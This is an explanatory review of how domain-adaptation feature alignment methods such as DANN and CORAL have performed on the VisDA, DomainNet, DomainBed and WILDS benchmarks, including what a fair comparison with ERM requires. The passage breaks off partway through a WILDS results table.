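# How feature alignment methods have performed on realistic distribution shifts and pretrained backbones

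## What feature alignment does and what a fair comparison requires

Feature alignment methods help a machine-learning model trained in one setting work in another where the inputs look different. The training data includes labelled examples from the first setting but only unlabelled examples from the second. Alignment methods add a term to training that gives the model's internal features a similar distribution in both settings, so that a classifier fitted to the labelled examples is more likely to work on the unlabelled ones. The two classical deep-learning versions, DANN and CORAL, date from the mid-2010s, and most of the testing since then has used image classification. The papers that introduced these methods reported gains over ordinary supervised training. It is harder to tell how much of those gains came from alignment, because the network, its starting weights, the image processing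 and the tuning often changed too.

### A tumour detector at a new hospital

Pathologists look for cancer in stained sections of lymph node, and a model can similarly classify small patches of a scanned slide as "tumour" or "normal". *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) builds a test of this task from Camelyon17, a collection of slides from five hospitals. Three hospitals supply labelled patches for training, a fourth supplies labelled patches for choosing settings, and the fifth is used for testing. Hospitals differ in their patients and staining protocols, so the same tissue can have different colours at different hospitals. Labelling takes an expert's time, while hospitals produce unlabelled slides routinely, and the benchmark includes 600,030 unlabelled patches from the fifth hospital.

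The three training hospitals are the source, the distribution that supplies labelled training data. The fifth hospital is the target, the distribution on which the model must work, and accuracy there is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), which many papers call "source-only", is ordinary supervised training that minimizes only the average loss on the labelled source patches. Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) trains on labelled source patches and unlabelled target patches. Domain generalization trains on labelled patches from several source hospitals, without access to the target.

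In UDA, DANN and CORAL match source features to target features. In domain generalization, they match features across the source domains, so a result in one setting is weak evidence about the other.

### DANN and CORAL in a training step

Both methods treat the network as two parts. A featurizer, usually a pretrained network called the backbone, turns an image into a vector of numbers, its features. Alignment acts on these features, which a smaller label predictor turns into a class.

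DANN, the domain-adversarial neural network, adds a third part: a domain classifier, which receives the features and predicts whether they came from a source or a target image. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, defined an objective that, in compact form, is

$$E = L_{\text{class}}-\lambda\,\bigl(L_{\text{dom}}^{S}+L_{\text{dom}}^{T}\bigr)$$

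Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the label predictor's average loss on the labelled source examples. $L_{\text{dom}}^{S}$ and $L_{\text{dom}}^{T}$ are the domain classifier's average losses on the source examples and the unlabelled target examples, and $\lambda$ sets their weight. The featurizer and the label predictor minimize $E$, while the domain classifier maximizes it by making its own loss small.

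In one training step, a batch of labelled source patches and a batch of unlabelled target patches both pass through the featurizer. The label predictor classifies the source patches only, while the domain classifier sorts both batches. Each classifier then moves its weights in the direction that reduces its own error. The featurizer moves in the direction that reduces the classification error and increases the domain classifier's error:

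$$w \leftarrow w-\mu\,\nabla_w\bigl[L_{\text{class}}-\lambda\,(L_{\text{dom}}^{S}+L_{\text{dom}}^{T})\bigr]$$

where $w$ stands for the featurizer's weights, $\nabla_w$ for the gradient with respect to them, and $\mu$ for the learning rate. The minus sign inside the square bracket is the whole trick. With a plus sign, training would make the two domains easier to tell apart. Ganin and Lempitsky's earlier paper, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), describes a simple way to get the minus sign in standard software, a gradient reversal layer between the featurizer and the domain classifier. On the forward pass the layer leaves the features unchanged, and on the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$. At test time only the featurizer and the label predictor remain in use.

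CORAL, short for correlation alignment, needs no domain classifier. It compares summary statistics of the two batches directly. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, defined the loss as

$$\ell_{CORAL}=\frac{1}{4d^2}\lVert C_S-C_T\rVert_F^2$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $C_S$ and $C_T$ are the covariance matrices of the source and target features, and the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. A covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. In a training step the network computes both matrices from the current batches, adds the CORAL loss, times a weight $\lambda$, to the classification loss on the source batch, and updates all its weights to reduce the total.

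The classification loss is necessary because, as Sun and Saenko point out, a network could reduce the CORAL loss to zero by mapping every image to a single point, and no classifier could work on such features. They set the CORAL weight $\lambda$ so that the two losses were about equal at the end of training. On the Office dataset, which has 31 kinds of office object photographed in three settings, average target accuracy over six source-target pairs was 72.1% with CORAL and 70.1% for the same kind of network without adaptation. On the pair they examined most closely, the covariance distance grew to at least 100 times larger when they set $\lambda$ to zero, so training on the classification loss alone did not bring the two domains together.

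Matching covariances is a weaker requirement than matching distributions. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) lists as a limitation that the method captures only second-order statistics and may lose higher-order structure. Two sets of features can have identical covariances and still be easy to tell apart, for instance because their means differ. Sagawa and colleagues used a version that also penalizes the squared distance between the means, so "CORAL" does not refer to the same loss in every paper.

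### What alignment controls and what it leaves alone

The reasoning behind DANN comes from a bound on target error that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2006. In the form that Ganin and colleagues give, and with the terms for finite sample size left out, it reads

$$R_T(\eta)\;\le\;R_S(\eta)+\hat d_{\mathcal H}(S,T)+\beta$$

For a classifier $\eta$ from a class $\mathcal{H}$, the target error $R_T$ is at most the source error $R_S$, plus a divergence between the two domains, plus $\beta$, the lowest combined source and target error of any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$. The divergence measures how well classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ can separate source inputs from target inputs. Later versions of the theorem instead compare how often pairs of classifiers disagree in each domain, but the bound still has three terms.

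The divergence is easy to estimate by training a classifier to separate source from target, measuring its error $\epsilon$ on held-out examples, and computing $2(1-2\epsilon)$. The estimate is 0 for a classifier at chance ($\epsilon=0.5$) and 1.8 for one that is wrong 5% of the time. Since no error rate exceeds 1, the bound holds trivially when the divergence is 1.8. The theorem is more useful as a reason to try alignment than as a prediction of target accuracy.

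DANN's two losses act on the first two terms of the bound. The classification loss reduces the source error, and the adversarial loss reduces the divergence, as far as the domain classifier can detect it. Neither loss controls $\beta$, which cannot be computed without target labels. When the bound is applied to learned features, $\beta$ depends on those features, so training that reduces the divergence can also increase $\beta$.

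Suppose half the patches at each hospital show tumour, and the featurizer places source tumours and target normals at point A, and source normals and target tumours at point B. The feature distributions match perfectly, so the divergence is zero, and the label predictor makes no errors on the source. Both training losses would look excellent, but the predictor is wrong on every target patch. Any classifier that is right about a point in one domain is wrong about it in the other, so the two error rates always add up to 1 and $\beta=1$. Even when the classes aren't swapped, matching can force errors if tumours are more common at one hospital than at the other.

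Alignment works when the easiest way to match the domains also puts the right classes together. Ganin and colleagues show this with a toy problem in which the source is two interlocking crescents of points, one per class, and the target is the source rotated by 35 degrees. DANN classified every source and target point correctly, while an ordinary network of the same size misclassified some target points. The rotation was modest and one curved boundary could separate the classes in both domains, so $\beta$ was small from the start. With a real target, a team has to assume that $\beta$ is small, because the unlabelled data cannot confirm it.

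### Later methods

Many of the methods that followed try to make it more likely that the right classes end up together. Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024), in *UDA-Bench*, reimplemented a range of them in a single framework for comparison. Those that matter most here are:

- CDAN (conditional domain-adversarial network) gives the domain classifier the model's class predictions as well as its features.
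- MCD (maximum classifier discrepancy) trains two label predictors to disagree on target images and trains the featurizer to remove the disagreement.
- MDD (margin disparity discrepancy) follows a similar plan with one extra classifier and a margin-based measure of disagreement.
- MCC (minimum class confusion) penalizes target predictions that spread probability over several classes, and has no domain classifier.
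- AFN (adaptive feature norm) pushes the feature vectors of both domains towards larger lengths.
- ToAlign (task-oriented alignment) aligns target features only with the part of the source features that is useful for classification.
- MemSAC keeps a memory of source features and trains similar source and target images to have consistent features.
- DALN (discriminator-free adversarial learning network) has no separate domain classifier and, as Chaddad, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification*, describe, reuses the class predictor in that role.
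- PMTrans mixes patches of source and target images inside a vision transformer, a newer type of backbone, to create an intermediate domain.

Some of these methods are not feature alignment in the strict sense. MCC acts on predictions, and Kalluri and colleagues class PMTrans as a pseudo-label method, which trains on the model's own predictions for target images. Because the methods differ, a poor result for DANN or CORAL doesn't prove that newer methods would also do poorly, and newer methods have often scored higher on the usual benchmarks.

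### What has to match before alignment gets the credit

Most papers in this field report a new method's accuracy next to an ERM baseline, and readers attribute the difference to the method. Kalluri and colleagues tested this assumption by taking the public code for several UDA methods, switching off every adaptation loss, and training on source data alone. This reduces each method to plain ERM, so the codebases should have reached the same target accuracy on the same data, but their accuracies varied considerably.

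The causes were ordinary engineering choices. The MDD code has a deeper classifier on top of the backbone. The MCC code adds batch normalization, a rescaling step, just before the classifier. The CDAN code averages predictions over ten crops of each test image, and the code for AdaMatch, a method that trains for consistent predictions, applies stronger augmentation to the source images. Any of these could help ERM as well. If a paper runs its own method with such an improvement but copies the ERM figure from an older paper without it, the reported gain combines the effect of the method with that of the improvement. This is a serious problem when gains are the size of Deep CORAL's two points on Office. The difference can be attributed to alignment only if both results use the same backbone and pretraining data, augmentation, tuning budget, selection rule and unlabelled data.

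A better backbone can raise target accuracy without any adaptation, and its starting weights matter as much as its design. Sagawa and colleagues tested Noisy Student, a self-training method, on a shift from photographs to sketches and got 39.7% accuracy with a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Another group had reported 32.6% for the same method and shift after training from scratch. Since two runs of the same method differed by seven points, small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

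Data augmentation means altering training images at random, for example by shifting colours or cutting out squares, while keeping their labels. On the tumour task, ERM reached 70.8% at the new hospital without augmentation and 82.0% with it. CORAL with the same augmentation reached 77.9%, about seven points above ERM without augmentation but four points below ERM with it. Comparing augmented CORAL with unaugmented ERM therefore credits alignment with a gain that came from augmentation. One of the random changes was colour jitter, which imitates differences in staining, so augmentation covered part of the shift without using target images. The four-point gap between CORAL and augmented ERM is less certain than this conclusion, because repeated runs of each method varied with a standard deviation of about seven points. The models also did not start from ImageNet weights.

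Tuning is hard to equalize across methods. Sagawa and colleagues gave each method ten random draws of its settings on each dataset. For ERM the search covered little beyond the learning rate. DANN also needed a weight for the adversarial loss, a second learning rate for the domain classifier and a ratio of unlabelled to labelled images, so the same ten draws covered its options more thinly. Methods that used unlabelled data did, however, get roughly twice the computation. Kalluri and colleagues kept each method's published settings, which saves thousands of hours of computing but can leave a method poorly tuned on a backbone its inventors never tried. Sagawa and colleagues got 36.1% from another self-training method, Pseudo-Label, on a shift where an earlier study got 40.6%, and they attributed the difference to tuning.

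The selection rule determines which settings and training checkpoint produce the reported result. Oracle selection uses target labels, which would not be available in a real deployment. For the tumour task, Sagawa and colleagues used labelled patches from the fourth hospital, which is neither source nor target. For the photograph-to-sketch task, they followed standard practice and used target labels, noting that this overstates performance. Kalluri and colleagues chose the stopping point using the test set. Using oracle selection for every method does not make the comparison entirely fair, because a method with more settings and less stable training has more to gain from a perfect choice.

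UDA methods have a legitimate advantage over ERM because they can use unlabelled data. A fair comparison between two UDA methods still requires that both use the same unlabelled images, and these should not include the test images. Most earlier work on two popular datasets, OfficeHome and CUB200, used the same target images for unlabelled training and for testing. Kalluri and colleagues instead held back 10% of the images for testing. The source of the unlabelled images also matters. For recognizing animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, Sagawa and colleagues had unlabelled images from 3,215 additional cameras but none from the test cameras. A method trained on these images can align the source data with data from the additional cameras, but not with data from the cameras it will be tested on.

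### Style shifts and shifts met in use

Even a fair comparison only supports conclusions about the kind of shift it tested. Much of the evidence for alignment comes from style shifts, in which the same object categories appear in a different medium. Standard examples include shifts from photographs to sketches, from computer renderings to photographs, and from handwritten digits to house numbers. These datasets are convenient because the change is obvious and the two domains are clearly separated.

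In practice, distribution shifts come from changes in who collected the data, where, when and with what equipment, such as a new hospital, camera or country. Several things tend to change together. A wildlife camera in a new location, for example, records different light, a different background and a different mix of species. There may be dozens or thousands of domains instead of two, and they can look similar even when the shift has a large effect on accuracy. There is no particular reason to expect a method that removes a uniform difference in style to handle all of this. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, DANN did better than ERM when the shift was from photographs to sketches, but worse when it was to a new hospital.

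The two kinds overlap somewhat. Training on synthetic images for use on real ones is a practical need, because renderings come already labelled, and Ganin and colleagues gave it as one of their reasons for developing DANN. A rendering-to-photograph benchmark closely matches the problem of a team doing this, but it is much less direct evidence for a team taking a tumour detector to a new hospital.

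## VisDA and DomainNet: the benchmarks on which alignment looked strong

Much of the reputation of feature alignment comes from two image benchmarks, VisDA-2017 and DomainNet. Each was the largest dataset for domain adaptation at its release, and both test a change of style. VisDA-2017 shifts from computer renderings to photographs, and DomainNet covers six styles, including photographs, paintings and sketches. On VisDA-2017, published alignment methods beat ERM by between 5 and almost 40 points. On DomainNet, the classical methods gained far less, and several fell below ERM.

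### How VisDA-2017 works

Peng, Usman and colleagues (2017) built the source domain of *VisDA* by rendering 1,907 3D models from twenty camera angles and under four lighting directions. This gave 152,397 images in 12 classes, such as aeroplane, knife and truck. The images needed almost no manual labelling, because each rendering inherits the label of its model.

The benchmark has two targets. The first consists of 55,388 objects cropped from Microsoft COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and the second of 72,372 objects cropped from frames of YouTube videos. The organizers included two because researchers often tuned their methods on labelled test images. Competitors could tune their methods with the COCO labels, but then had to adapt to the YouTube images without labels.

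On either target, a method trains on the same unlabelled images that it later classifies, as in most earlier work on OfficeHome and CUB200.

Later papers often report results on the COCO photographs, whose labels are public. Saito, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, adapted to these photographs and tested on them. They tried three values for the number of featurizer updates per training step. Accuracy rose from 69.7% at the lowest value to 71.9% at the highest, which is the figure later papers quote. Choosing the best of three results on the test images is a mild form of oracle selection.

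The usual VisDA score is the average of the accuracies on the 12 classes, so every class counts equally, whereas overall accuracy counts every image equally. If one class has 10,000 images and another has 2,000, a ten-point improvement on the larger class raises overall accuracy five times as much as the same improvement on the smaller one, but both raise the class average by the same amount. The two scores can therefore rank methods differently.

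### The published record on VisDA-2017

The organizers' baselines used AlexNet, a 2012 network, pretrained on ImageNet. After training on renderings, it correctly classified 99.9% of held-out renderings but only 28.1% of the COCO photographs. Deep CORAL raised accuracy on the photographs to 45.5%. DAN (deep adaptation network) reached 51.6% by reducing the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between the average source and target features after a kernel function transforms them.

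With ResNet-101, a much deeper network, Saito and colleagues got 52.4% from ERM, 57.4% from DANN, 61.1% from an MMD method and 71.9% from their own method, MCD. Although DANN was 5 points better than ERM overall, it did better on seven classes and worse on five, sometimes by large margins. Its accuracy on bicycles was 77.7%, against 53.3% for ERM, but on plants it was 51.9%, against 81.0%. One would expect this pattern if matching the domains mixed up some of the classes.

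Even the 5-point gain depends on which ERM result one uses. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) reports the same 57.4% for DANN but 49.4% for ERM with ResNet-101, a gain of 8 points. *Domain Gap Estimation for Source Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Many Classifiers* (2022) reports two ERM results for this network, 52.4% and 46.6%, and DANN's gain over the lower one would be almost 11 points. The ERM results differ even more on individual classes. Accuracy on bicycles is 53.3% in one of these sources and 6.1% in another. These results support a gain for DANN on VisDA, but its size is uncertain by a factor of two.

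CDAN is designed to avoid such mix-ups. *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2017) gives the domain classifier the outer product $\mathbf f\otimes\mathbf g$ of the features $\mathbf f$ and the predicted class probabilities $\mathbf g$, so its input contains every feature multiplied by every probability. The domain classifier can then compare source images that the model classifies as trucks with target images that it also classifies as trucks. This only helps if the predictions on the target are mostly right, so one variant gives confident predictions more weight. When the product has more than 4,096 entries, a random projection replaces it. The full product can therefore be used with up to 341 features for VisDA's 12 classes, but only 11 for DomainNet's 345.

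CDAN reached 66.8% on VisDA with ResNet-50. This is not directly comparable with MCD's 71.9%, because CDAN used a smaller backbone and its stated protocol averages over three runs, which is different from averaging over classes. CDAN's tuning was stricter than most because it used importance-weighted cross-validation, which estimates target error from labelled source examples by giving more weight to those that resemble the target.

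The next large improvement came from outside feature alignment. Self-ensembling, which won the 2017 competition, trains a student network on labelled renderings and penalizes it when its predictions differ from those of a teacher network on images from both domains. The teacher is a running average of the student's past weights. With ResNet-152, this method raised accuracy on the YouTube images from 45.3% to 92.8%, close to the 93.4% the organizers got by training a similar network on labelled YouTube images. The second- and third-place teams did use discrepancy measures such as MMD, and reached 87.7% and 85.4%.

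Alignment later caught up by taking classes into account. *Contrastive Adaptation Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) introduced CAN, which brings source and target images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, using estimated classes for the target. With ResNet-101 it reached 87.2% on the COCO photographs, against 84.3% for self-ensembling. *Generate To Adapt* (2017) aligned the domains using a network that generates images, and reached 77.1% with ResNet-152.

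The table gives the main results as percentages and the gains in percentage points. JMMD (joint MMD) applies MMD to the combined outputs of several layers.

| Method | Backbone | ERM, COCO | Adapted, COCO | Gain, COCO | Gain, YouTube | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep CORAL | AlexNet | 28.1 | 45.5 | 17.4 | 14.5 | Peng, Usman and colleagues |
| DAN | AlexNet | 28.1 | 51.6 | 23.5 | 19.0 | Peng, Usman and colleagues |
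| JMMD | ResNeXt-152 | 41.2 | 64.5 | 23.3 | 19.8 | Peng, Usman and colleagues |
| DANN | ResNet-101 | 52.4 | 57.4 | 5.0 | – | Saito and colleagues |
| MMD | ResNet-101 | 52.4 | 61.1 | 8.7 | – | Saito and colleagues |
| MCD | ResNet-101 | 52.4 | 71.9 | 19.5 | – | Saito and colleagues |
| Generate To Adapt | ResNet-152 | 44.5 | 77.1 | 32.6 | 31.4 | *Generate To Adapt* |
| Self-ensembling | ResNet-101 | 49.4 | 84.3 | 34.9 | – | *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* |
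| CAN | ResNet-101 | 49.4 | 87.2 | 37.8 | – | *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* |

The four methods with results on both targets are the best evidence that the gains are real. Their gains were 1 to 5 points smaller on the YouTube images than on the COCO photographs, but each method kept most of its gain. Some of the difference may come from tuning on COCO labels, and some from the images themselves. Alignment worked on this shift, although papers report gains of different sizes.

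### Smaller gains on DomainNet

DomainNet has 345 classes, compared with VisDA's 12. *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the dataset, which contains about 600,000 images in six domains: photographs ("real"), sketches, paintings, clip art, infographics and quick drawings from an online game. Each domain is split into 70% for training and 30% for testing, so researchers can adapt to one set of target images and test on another. However, there is no separate target domain for tuning, and researchers commonly tune with target labels.

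DomainNet's six domains give 30 source-target pairs. With AlexNet, average accuracy across these pairs was 17.8% for ERM, 19.1% for DANN and 19.7% for DAN. Both alignment methods gained less than 2 points over ERM, whereas DAN gained 23.5 points on VisDA with the same backbone.

Peng, Huang and colleagues then pooled five domains as the source and used the sixth as the target. The additional labelled data helped ERM more than it helped the alignment methods. ERM averaged 32.9%, DANN 32.6%, DAN 32.1% and JAN, the network built on JMMD, 29.6%. The researchers call this negative transfer, meaning that adaptation left accuracy below ERM's. DANN's deficit is smaller than the variation between runs, so "no gain" is a fairer description of its result, but JAN's 3.3-point deficit is clear.

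MCD did much better, with 38.5%. However, MCD used ResNet-101 while DANN and DAN used AlexNet, so part of MCD's lead may come from its backbone. The comparison also includes only one ERM result for methods that used three different backbones.

The new method in the same paper matches simple statistics, as CORAL does, but with several sources. For $N$ source domains with features $X_1,\dots,X_N$ and target features $X_T$, it penalizes

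$$\sum_{k=1}^{2}\Bigl(\frac1N\sum_{i}\lVert \mathbb E(X_i^k)-\mathbb E(X_T^k)\rVert_2+\binom N2^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\lVert \mathbb E(X_i^k)-\mathbb E(X_j^k)\rVert_2\Bigr)$$

where $k=1$ compares average features and $k=2$ compares average squared features. The first sum brings each source closer to the target, and the second brings the sources closer to one another. A version with paired classifiers, borrowed from MCD, reached 42.6%. With only the first sum it reached 39.7%, and with only the second 34.4%, which is 1.5 points above the ERM result. Most of the benefit thus came from the unlabelled target images. Matching the sources to one another added little by itself.

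The number of classes explains some of the contrast with VisDA. Peng, Huang and colleagues increased the number of classes from 20 to 345 when adapting from paintings to photographs. All the methods did well with few classes and lost accuracy as the number grew, but at different rates. Self-ensembling was the best method with few classes and the worst with more than 150. On the full dataset with pooled sources, it averaged 16.1%, about half of ERM's accuracy. A method that trains on its own predictions learns less when most of them are wrong, and the same is true of class-aware alignment. A VisDA ranking is therefore not a reliable guide for a task with hundreds of classes.

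### Two controlled tests that disagree about DANN and CORAL

Two later studies compared the methods on DomainNet with the same backbone, augmentation and tuning budget. In the first, Sagawa and colleagues checked their code before testing it on WILDS. They used 120,906 labelled photographs as the source and 48,212 unlabelled sketches as the target, and tested on another 20,916 sketches. Every method started from a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights.

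| Method | Accuracy on photographs (source) | Accuracy on sketches (target) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.5 | 35.9 |
| CORAL | 79.1 | 33.6 |
| DANN | 77.8 | 39.4 |
| SwAV | 79.0 | 38.2 |
| Noisy Student | 82.0 | 39.7 |
| FixMatch | 80.8 | 50.2 |

DANN gained 3.5 points on sketches, the target, but lost almost 5 on photographs, the source, which matters if the model must still work on source data. CORAL lost accuracy on both. SwAV, which continues pretraining on unlabelled images before ordinary fine-tuning, did nearly as well as DANN without any alignment loss. FixMatch did much better than the others. It takes the model's confident prediction on a lightly altered target image and trains the model to give the same answer on a heavily altered copy.

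In this test, the one with oracle selection, Sagawa and colleagues used the labels of the 48,212 training sketches to choose the settings and the stopping point. Selection alone is unlikely to explain the 14-point gap between FixMatch and ERM, but it could more easily explain DANN's 3.5 points.

The second study, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), introduced DomainBed, a testbed that trains every method under the same conditions on seven datasets, including DomainNet. Each domain in turn is the unseen target, and the method trains on labelled images from all the others. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random combinations of settings for every method and target, and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

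DomainBed also compares three ways of choosing among the 20 combinations. The first uses held-out images from the source domains, the second leaves out one source domain at a time and tests on it, and the third uses target labels. The averages on DomainNet were:

| How settings were chosen | ERM | CORAL | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out source images | 41.2 | 41.8 | 38.4 |
| Leaving out one source domain | 40.8 | 41.9 | 37.5 |
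| Target labels | 41.6 | 42.1 | 38.3 |

CORAL is now slightly ahead of ERM and DANN is about 3 points behind, the reverse of the order on sketches. The averages over all seven datasets are nearly equal, at 67.0% for ERM, 67.2% for CORAL and 66.4% for DANN, when the settings are chosen using held-out source images.

The two studies disagree mainly because they used the methods for different tasks. Sagawa and colleagues did UDA, so DANN's domain classifier compared photographs with real target sketches. DomainBed tests domain generalization, so the classifier compared only source domains. In that setting, DANN might remove information that separates clip art from paintings without making the features better suited to sketches. *SelfReg* (2021), a later paper that uses DomainBed, has a separate category for methods originally designed to train on target examples. Peng, Huang and colleagues got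 a small benefit from matching only the sources, which is consistent with this explanation.

Differences in model selection do not account for the reversal. If DANN had needed target labels to find good settings, it should have recovered in the last row of the table, but it stayed more than 3 points below ERM. The test is imperfect because DomainBed used target labels only to choose settings, while Sagawa and colleagues also used them to decide when to stop training.

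CORAL's poor result on sketches is harder to explain, because it also had access to the target. Small batches are one possible explanation. Each batch held 96 images, with at least three unlabelled images for every labelled one, so CORAL had at most 24 photographs from which to estimate the covariances of 2,048 features. Those photographs could cover at most 24 of the 345 classes, and the sketches in the same batch would mostly show other classes. Small batches probably affect DANN less, because its domain classifier keeps its weights from one batch to the next. None of these studies tested this explanation, and the result covers only one pair of domains, so it does not establish that CORAL is generally worse than DANN for UDA.

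DomainBed's strongest lesson is that its baseline, ERM, beat the best earlier published results on four datasets. On Office-Home, a collection of office and household objects in four styles, it scored 67.5% against 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, and add that competing methods might also improve with the same advantages.

### Later competitions and papers

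The VisDA-2021 competition moved away from renderings. Competitors trained models on ImageNet and classified images from collections with shifted distributions, and some of these images showed objects outside the training classes. The winning entry relied on BEiT, a vision transformer pretrained to fill in hidden patches of images, so its win is weak evidence that any particular adaptation step helped.

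DANN and CDAN now serve mostly as reference points or as components of other methods. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* compares seven adaptation methods on VisDA with ResNet-101, and DANN scores lowest, 30 points below CAN. CDAN's 66.8%, on a smaller backbone, is also well below the later results. When Chaddad and colleagues re-ran methods on the older Office-31 dataset, they got the best accuracy, 91.6%, from SSRT, which adapts a vision transformer by refining the model's own predictions.

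Researchers still use adversarial alignment. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines a domain classifier like DANN's with contrastive learning, which trains the network to give two altered copies of an image similar features. The method trains the featurizer on unlabelled images from both domains, freezes it, and then fits a classifier to the labelled source images. The paper reports gains on Office-31, Office-Home and DomainNet. The method does particularly well when training starts from random weights, so the gains may be smaller with a pretrained backbone. The paper's theory assumes that, once the features match, the same features imply the same label probabilities in both domains, which unlabelled data cannot confirm.

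### Problems with the images and labels

The VisDA-2017 organizers excluded photographs less than 70 pixels wide or high. When they put these images back, the COCO target grew by 35,591 images, and accuracy fell from 41.2% to 26.3% for ERM with ResNeXt-152 and from 64.5% to 47.7% for JMMD. JMMD's advantage over ERM only shrank from 23.3 to 21.4 points, so the exclusion made the benchmark easier without favouring alignment much.

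ImageNet pretraining is a larger complication. Every competitor in 2017 started from ImageNet weights, so the networks had learned from a huge number of labelled photographs before training on renderings. Peng, Usman and colleagues wrote that this made adaptation considerably easier and warned that fields such as medical imaging have no comparable labelled collection. The VisDA results therefore show how well a network that already has good features for photographs can recover those features after training on renderings.

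The labels for five of DomainNet's six domains come from web searches that combined a class name with a style, such as "aeroplane painting". Peng, Huang and colleagues found that many of the results were wrong, so twenty annotators spent about 2,500 hours removing bad images. The team kept only the images that two annotators accepted, 423,500 out of 1.2 million. The quick drawings came from the game's public data, with 500 for each class. These two parts add up to 596,000 images, but the paper's comparison of datasets lists 569,010, so the size of the dataset is slightly unclear.

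Infographics are hard to classify even with labelled training data. A ResNet-101 trained on labelled infographics reached only 34.5% accuracy on other infographics, compared with 80.1% for the same experiment on photographs. Cluttered images, wrong labels and the smaller number of examples could all contribute, but these accuracies don't show how much each one matters. A low score on this domain therefore cannot be attributed to failed adaptation alone, and it lowers every average over the six domains.

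Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raise a more practical objection, that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect a small labelled set of them. They suggest that medical images from different hospitals, or self-driving cars in different cities, would make more realistic tests.

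## WILDS: hospitals, camera traps, satellites and text

WILDS is a benchmark of distribution shifts that arise when models are deployed, such as a new hospital, a new wildlife camera, a later year or a different country. It is close to the kind of test Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz asked for. In 2021 its organizers ran DANN and CORAL with unlabelled data on six of its datasets, and neither method beat ERM on any of them. Other methods have since beaten ERM by wide margins, mostly through pretraining, augmentation or self-training.

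### Ten datasets, eight with unlabelled data

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets from real applications. Each divides its examples into domains, such as hospitals or cameras, and on each, a model trained by ERM does much worse out of distribution than on its source data.

The first release had only labelled data, so it tested domain generalization. Koh and colleagues compared ERM with three methods that use the domain labels of the training examples. CORAL matches features across the source domains, IRM (invariant risk minimization) looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every source domain, and Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) gives more weight to the domains with the highest loss. None of the three closed the gap between source and target performance. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and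 colleagues, 2023) cites this result and DomainBed's as evidence that existing methods do poorly on new domains.

One possible reason is that these methods had no target data. WILDS 2.0, the 2021 extension by Sagawa and colleagues, tests this by adding 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets. The other two are a code-completion task, where every example already has a label, and a task on microscope images of genetically altered cells, for which unlabelled images are rare. The labelled data and evaluation metrics did not change, so older results remain comparable. Unlike VisDA, WILDS keeps the unlabelled examples separate from the test examples.

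| Dataset | Task | What changes | Unlabelled examples used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or normal tissue | Hospital | 600,030 from the target | Accuracy |
| FMoW | 62 land uses in satellite images | Year and region | 173,208 from the target | Accuracy in the worst region |
| iWildCam | 182 animal species | Camera | 819,120 from other cameras | Macro F1 |
| PovertyMap | Wealth of an area in a satellite image | Country | 55,275 from the target | Correlation, urban or rural, whichever is lower |
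| GlobalWheat | Positions of wheat heads in a field | Place, time and sensor | 8,997 from the target | Detection accuracy |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Biological activity of a molecule | Molecular scaffold | 517,048 from the target | Average precision |
| Amazon | Star rating of a review | Reviewer | 268,761 from the target | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |
| CivilComments | Toxic or harmless comment | Demographic group mentioned | 1,551,515 from the same news-comment collection | Accuracy in the worst group |

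Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each species and then averages over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. Several other scores depend on the group where the model performs worst. A method can therefore raise average accuracy on FMoW without improving its benchmark score if accuracy in the worst region stays the same.

### Choosing settings without target labels

Sagawa and colleagues followed the same procedure on every dataset as on the tumour task. They tried ten random settings for each method and chose among them using labelled validation domains. On FMoW, the validation images date from the years between the source and target periods. The researchers then repeated the chosen run with 3 to 10 random seeds, depending on the dataset. The study took more than 600 experiments and 7,000 hours of GPU time.

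ERM used the same data augmentation as the other methods on the image classification and regression tasks. No method used augmentation on the molecules, the text or the wheat photographs.

DANN and CORAL may have performed worse than they could have because the search range for the alignment weight $\lambda$ was 0.1 to 10. Both methods reduce to ordinary supervised training as $\lambda$ approaches zero, so a range that included smaller values would probably have let them match ordinary training in some of the comparisons where they did worse.

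### DANN and CORAL on six datasets

The table gives out-of-distribution scores on six of the eight datasets, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets. It omits GlobalWheat because neither method carries over easily to detection, and CivilComments because its labelled and unlabelled comments come from the same distribution, so there is nothing to align.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | DANN | CORAL against ERM | DANN against ERM |
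|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 82.0 (7.4) | 77.9 (6.6) | 68.4 (9.2) | Tie | Loss |
| FMoW | 34.8 (1.5) | 34.1 (0.6) | 34.6 (1.7) | Tie | Tie |
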